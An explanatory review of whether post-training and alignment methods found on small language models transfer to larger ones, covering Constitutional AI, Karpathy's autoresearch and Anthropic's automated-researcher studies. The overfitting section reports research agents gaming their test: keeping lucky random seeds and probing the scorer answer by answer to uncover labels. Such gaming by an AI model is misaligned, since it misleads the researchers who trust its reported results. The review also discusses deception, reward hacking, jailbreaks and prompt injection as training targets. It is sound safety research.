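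*Beyond Imitation* (2026) proposes a test for individual solutions. The test shows the student the first part of a correct solution and measures how often the student can finish it. A correct solution may be of little use to a student that can't continue from the teacher's intermediate steps. Unlike parameter count, this test measures the student's starting ability directly.

The teacher can also be trained to write in a way that the student can more easily imitate, as Lei, Chen and colleagues (2026) do in *TeacherGRPO*. Doing this with ordinary distillation destroyed the teacher's own reasoning, but their reinforcement learning method avoided this and produced better students than the methods they compared it with. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) describes related work with teachers that can be adjusted between long reasoning and none. Students typically did best when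 the teacher was at an intermediate setting.

Another approach is on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own attempts and the teacher scores them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the student then gets corrections for the situations it reaches. A small model that copies a strong teacher's solutions never sees how to recover from its own mistakes, because the teacher doesn't make them.

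### Constitutional AI on models of about 8 billion parameters

Constitutional AI uses feedback from AI, instead of human labels for harm, to train a model to be less harmful. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic developed it in *Constitutional AI* (2022), mainly on a model with 52 billion parameters. In the first stage, the model answers harmful requests, criticises each answer according to a written principle, and rewrites it. The model is then fine-tuned on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model picks the less harmful of two answers, and these choices provide the reward for reinforcement learning.

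As with self-correction by prompting, the first stage can help only if the rewritten answer is better than the original, as *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) also states. Bad revisions matter more here because the model then trains on them. Bai and colleagues found that more capable models were much better at identifying harm, which gave some reason to expect trouble with small ones.

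Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, tried the method on Llama 3 8B. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%. The conversational helpfulness score also fell by 9.8%, with most of the loss in the second turn, and the model began repeating polite closing sentences over and over.

Zhang concludes that self-improvement may emerge only in larger models. The experiment gives little support for that, because it included no larger model and Zhang traced the repetition to strings of emojis in the revised answers used for training. Zhang acknowledges that cleaning the data might have prevented the repetition, but did not do it. The experiment also differed from Anthropic's. Anthropic started from a model already trained with human feedback to be helpful, while Zhang started from one fine-tuned on a general set of instructions. Zhang also replaced the reinforcement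 learning algorithm with a simpler method and had GPT-4o choose the preferred answers. The repetition could therefore come from the training procedure or a weak starting model. The drop in successful attacks shows that an 8-billion-parameter model can benefit.

*How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (Chacón Menke and Tan, 2025) tested only the criticism and rewriting steps of constitutional AI, without training models on the results. It used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, after removing their tendency to refuse harmful requests. Two models based on Llama produced far fewer harmful answers after revision. Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 often failed to identify the harm, and some critiques suggested ways to improve a harmful answer.

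All four models are about the same size, so capacity can't easily explain the difference. One likely cause is the removal of refusals beforehand, which lowered the Qwen model's score on a test of everyday moral judgement from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to guessing, but hardly changed Llama's. Qwen still scored 82.1% on multiple-choice questions about illegal activities, so it seems to have kept much of the relevant knowledge but not applied it when asked for an open-ended critique. Chacón Menke and Tan suggest that prompts designed for each model might help.

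Starting ability probably mattered too. The more successful Llama model had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, while the ordinary one often recognised a problem but only added a warning, leaving the harmful content in place.

### One recipe for every size

Researchers still often use identical settings across model sizes. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) fine-tunes Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters using the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data. As in the optimizer comparisons, a difference between sizes could then come from the learning rate rather than from size itself.

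*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) is designed to measure that effect. It varies one setting at a time on Qwen3 and Llama models, including mixture-of-experts models with up to 235 billion parameters, to find how the best learning rate and batch size change with model size, family and data. It also checks whether lower loss on held-out examples means better performance on the task.

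## Reports of methods carried from small models to larger ones

Most of the experiments described so far tested a known method at several model sizes. Developers more often try many ideas on a small model and use only the best on a larger one. Muon went from a hobbyists' contest to Kimi K2 this way. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, however, failed on its small models and worked only after the company moved to larger ones.

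Carrying over the winner of a search is a harder test than running a fixed method at two sizes, because the winner's score on the small model is usually too high. If someone tries 150 changes that have no effect, and scores vary randomly between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best change will typically appear to improve the score by about 2.6 points. A gain can also be real but depend on something peculiar to the small model or the test. A trial on a larger model can reveal both problems because the winner wasn't chosen for its score there.

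AI agents have made such searches easy to run. An agent can edit the training code, run an experiment, read the result and try again hundreds of times without a person involved. In 2026, Andrej Karpathy and two teams at Anthropic ran searches of this kind on small models and then tried some of the results on larger ones.

### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026 Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, set an AI agent to improve the training of nanochat, his small open-source language model. He called the system autoresearch. According to *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026), the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped.

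The agent worked on a 12-layer version of nanochat and kept changes that lowered the loss on held-out text. Karpathy then applied them to a 24-layer version. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) reports that the "time to GPT-2" fell 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. The measure is how long eight H100 chips take to train a model that beats the original GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests. The changes therefore still helped on a larger model and by a different measure of success.

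Some of the changes may have carried over because they fixed oversights. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat’s leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026) mentions a missing scaling factor in the attention mechanism and some embeddings that had no regularization (a restraint against overfitting). Fixing such faults is likely to help at any model size. Part of the 11% improvement came from fixing faults in nanochat's code, so a laboratory whose recipe never had them would gain less.

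Tuned settings are less safe to carry over. A month earlier, Karpathy had found that nanochat's batch size of about 500,000 tokens, which was tuned on the 12-layer model, was too small for a 26-layer model. Doubling it to a million cut the larger model's training time from 2.91 to 2.76 hours. An agent that tunes the batch size on 12 layers could easily choose one that is too small for larger models again.

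The larger model was only about 4.8 times the size of the smaller one. The model pages *d12 optimized 286m seed1* and *nanochat d24* list 286 million parameters for a 12-layer nanochat and about 1.38 billion for a 24-layer one. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses 104 billion active parameters for each token, about 75 times the 24-layer model's total.

The 11% also measures all the changes together, so a few strong ones could account for it while others did nothing at 24 layers. Small differences are hard to measure in this kind of work. Prime Intellect, which had AI models compete to speed up similar small training runs, warns that real improvements are hard to distinguish from the effect of the random seed.

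Karpathy expects every leading laboratory to adopt the approach, with many agents tuning small models and people or agents promoting the best ideas to progressively larger ones. Testing ideas in stages would catch those whose gains fade with model size before they were used in an expensive run. It would miss ideas that help only large models, because they would never pass the first stage.

### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

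Anthropic's first study of this kind, published in April 2026, was about weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model labels the training data for a stronger one. Researchers use this setup to imitate a problem people may one day face, which is supervising AI systems more capable than they are. The aim is for the stronger model to end up better than the weak one.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as the teacher and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model as the student. The main task was to decide which of two chat answers people would prefer. They measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

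PGR = (student trained on the teacher's labels − teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − teacher)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time, and a student trained on the teacher's labels is right 70% of the time, the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means that the student trained on the teacher's labels is no better than the teacher, and a PGR of 1 means that it does as well as the student trained on correct labels.

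Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing code and findings, and reached 0.97. The agents' work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000. It was possible because the models were small, so each fine-tuning run took less than two hours.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes testing two of the agents' ideas on new tasks at the same model size before trying a larger model. The hyperparameters could be adjusted, but the methods could not. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 at judging solutions to mathematics problems and 0.47 at judging code. The other idea reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's zero-shot predictions, which were much weaker for code than for mathematics.

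One of the two ideas had already failed on a new task at the same model size, because an ability the method needed was missing on that task. A smaller model might lack that ability too.

### The attempt on Claude Sonnet 4

Wen and colleagues then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's training system and data about which chat answers people found more helpful. The best configuration improved the result on held-out data by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

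The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that Anthropic had applied the winning method to Sonnet 4 and that its effect had vanished. According to the technical report by Wen and colleagues, the method applied was a different one, EM Posterior, which had reached a PGR of 0.78 on the small models. The report doesn't describe any test on Sonnet 4 of the winning method, which had reached 0.97. The mistake probably comes from Anthropic's own summary, which says that the team tried the "most effective method".

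EM Posterior looks for the teacher's mistakes by consulting the strong model before training it. It works in four steps:

1. It asks the untrained strong model which of two answers is better, using several wordings and both orders, and records how strongly the model prefers one.
2. It estimates how reliable the teacher is on each kind of comparison, using clues such as the teacher's confidence and whether the strong model agrees.
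3. It combines the teacher's label with the strong model's preference by Bayes' rule, which gives a probability that each answer is the better one.
4. It trains the student on these probabilities, uses the student's new predictions to improve the estimates, and repeats the cycle once.

Suppose the teacher prefers answer B, and on comparisons of this kind it is right 70% of the time. If the strong model gives answer A an 80% chance of being better, the combined probability for A is

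0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

and the method overrules the teacher. If the strong model gives A only a 52% chance, the combined probability is 0.32 and the teacher's label stands. A strong model with no clear preferences therefore corrects almost nothing, and the student learns from roughly the same labels as before.

In the Sonnet 4 test, Wen and colleagues found that the base model's preferences on the production data were too weak to correct many labels, even though Sonnet 4 is far more capable than a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The team had asked the model only for a single letter, A or B. They suspect that this failed to draw out what the model knew, and that letting it reason before choosing might have worked better. The pairs of answers in the production data may also have been harder to tell apart.

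This attempt shows that a method can depend on a signal that nobody thought to check for in the new setting. Measuring the base model's preferences on a few hundred of the production comparisons before training would probably have predicted the failure. Because this was one attempt with one method, and the data and training system changed along with the model, it does not show that this method, or weak-to-strong methods in general, stop working as models grow.

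### Fixes for ten alignment failures

Methods from Anthropic's next study carried over to larger models more successfully. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train ten kinds of unwanted behaviour out of small open models. The behaviours included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

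Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each method was a program that trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. The agents could not use a stronger model's outputs as training data, and the researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

Each benchmark score was the fraction of the gap between the model's original result and a perfect result that the method closed. For example, a method that raises a model's result from 0.40 to 0.70, where 1 is perfect, closes half of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores over several benchmarks, which falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. Chen and colleagues then ran a selected method for each failure on one larger model.

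| Failure | Small model | Gap closed on the small model | Larger model | Size ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% | Qwen3.5-4B | 2 |
| Deception | Gemma-2-2B | 82% | Gemma-2-9B | 4.5 |
| Prompt injection | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% | Qwen3.5-4B | 2 |
| Jailbreaks | Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 67% | Olmo-3-7B | 1.8 |
| Social bias | Olmo-3-7B | 60% | Phi-4 (14B) | 2 |
| Privacy violation | Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 57% | Phi-4 (14B) | 3.7 |
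| Power seeking | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% | Phi-4 (14B) | 4.7 |
| Hallucination | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% | Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7 |
| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo-3-7B | 39% | Phi-4 (14B) | 2 |
| Sycophancy | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% | Qwen3.5-4B | 2 |

(Prompt injection means following instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output. Reward hacking means exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants.)

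All ten methods still outperformed the untrained larger model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Anthropic summarises this as methods remaining effective on models up to 4.7 times larger. That ratio applies only to power seeking, and in six of the ten cases the larger model was at most twice the size. Four of the pairs also cross between model families. Success on those pairs suggests that a method doesn't depend on the traits of one family, but the change of family makes the effect of size harder to judge.

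The best method against deception may help explain why these fixes carried over. It records Gemma's answers to plain questions, then trains the model to give the same answers when a user presses it to say something else. It also uses pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a statement in them is true, so that the model learns to correct false statements without contradicting true ones. The method works only if the model already knows the facts, and larger models usually know more. A much smaller model might get many of the facts wrong and learn to insist on its errors.

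Of the proposed methods, 74% also built training examples from the model's own outputs. Running such a method on a larger model can produce new examples suited to that model. This may avoid the trouble that some small student models had with solutions written by a much stronger teacher model.

Chen and colleagues plot the larger models' scores next to those of the untrained versions without giving figures for the gains, so the study shows the direction of the effect more clearly than its size. On the small models, the agents' best methods beat proposals from 28 human researchers, who could not refine their ideas after seeing results. The study did not run competing methods on the larger models, so it is unknown whether the agents' methods would keep that lead.

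The benchmark used for the larger models was not entirely independent either, because Chen and colleagues had used it to choose which of the leading methods to carry over. Petri is a better check because they had not used it to select anything before this test. It is an auditing tool in which one AI model invents difficult situations for another and a judge scores the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The trained larger models were generally safer than the untrained ones on Petri too.

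Side effects could also change with model size. On the small models, scores on a test of following precise instructions fell in all ten cases, and in five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The check for damaged abilities did not flag these drops because its samples were too small to rule out drops of less than about 11 to 13 points. A developer would need to know whether a larger model's scores fall as much.

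### Searches run on the large model itself

The same report describes an experiment on a much more capable model, though this was not a further test of transfer. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

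Sonnet 5, the weaker of the two models, acted as the researcher, but every trial ran on Opus 4.8, so the experiment did not carry a method over from a small model. The result shows that a less capable AI can find useful training data for a more capable one. It provides no evidence about whether the fixes found on Gemma or Qwen would work on Opus. The search used Petri to pick its winner, so Petri was not an independent test here.

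Two other searches ran directly on open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Each used twelve agents with eight chips apiece for a week, or about 16,000 chip-hours. A search on one of the small models took at most 240 chip-hours for a single failure. Both larger searches found methods that improved all ten behaviours they scored.

Relying on transfer is unnecessary when a search on the target model is affordable. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples can be cheap enough for such a search, even on a commercial model, but pretraining is far too expensive.

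Wen and colleagues point out that ideas agents find on small models may do worse than ideas they would find by working directly on the large model. The Opus experiment could have tested this by including the fixes from the small models for comparison.

### Overfitting by automated search

An agent that tries hundreds of methods against the same test will find some that raise the test score more than they improve performance on the task. In the weak-to-strong study, agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some agents trained models with many random seeds, kept the one that happened to score best and used it to train the next. Others changed a single answer and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label.

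Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected. But Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited scoring in effect turned their test set into a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods. The 0.97 is therefore probably too high an estimate for new data. Submission limits prevented these tricks only when they were extremely strict, at around ten submissions in hundreds of hours.

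Harder test questions did not always expose the problem. In one case, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a math question was usually right, so it could ignore the teacher. This was also true of the harder questions meant to test generalization. A larger model trained with this shortcut would probably do well on the same test too. A method can therefore transfer to a larger model without solving the intended problem.

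Chen and colleagues measured how much the choice of tests matters by having agents work on prompt injection using one benchmark instead of several. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0% on another, and it made the model worse on a third. It helped on a fourth, which involves using tools, so the method had not completely overfit.

The result was clearer for jailbreaks, where three teams of agents each worked on a different benchmark and raised their scores on it. On benchmarks the teams had not seen, their winning methods' scores differed from the untrained model's by less than 0.03 on average. Many of the high-scoring methods simply made the model refuse more requests, including harmless ones, and a separate check rejected these methods.

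Even with several benchmarks, the last part of the search may add little. Chen and colleagues used Petri, on which lower scores are safer, to audit methods from different points in the ranking. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the middle of the ranking scored 5.4, and the top method scored 5.7. For prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The researchers caution that four methods for each of two failures are too few to tell whether progress stops. But a developer who carries only the top method to a larger model may be choosing it for differences that don't matter outside the benchmarks.

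All of this overfitting occurred without any change in model size, so when a method found by automated search fails on a larger model, the cause may be overfitting during the search rather than the change in size. Testing the method on fresh data with the original small model would help distinguish these causes and would take very little compute.

### Successes, failures and ideas left behind

These reports are not a random sample of attempts. People are more likely to announce an 11% speed-up than a set of changes that did nothing on the larger model, and laboratories must have made many attempts that they never described. Anthropic's account of the Sonnet 4 failure is a useful exception, though it appeared alongside a striking success on small models.

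Each report also contains very few trials at the larger size: one set of changes for nanochat, one method for Sonnet 4, and one larger model for each alignment failure. The ten results from Chen and colleagues are the broadest evidence here, and they agree with one another, but they come from one research team that used one procedure for choosing methods and tested a narrow range of sizes.

Automated searches could make the record less selective, because the agents log every attempt. Wen and colleagues suggest publishing such logs so that other researchers can learn from the failures. In their own log, ideas that used reinforcement learning or in-context learning mostly failed. They attribute this to the small models' limited abilities and think some of these ideas might work on more capable models. Conversely, an idea that relies on a strong model's zero-shot ability might fail on a small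 one.

Karpathy's agent likewise discarded about 680 changes because they did not help a 12-layer model. None of these reports describes anyone later trying the rejected ideas on the larger model.
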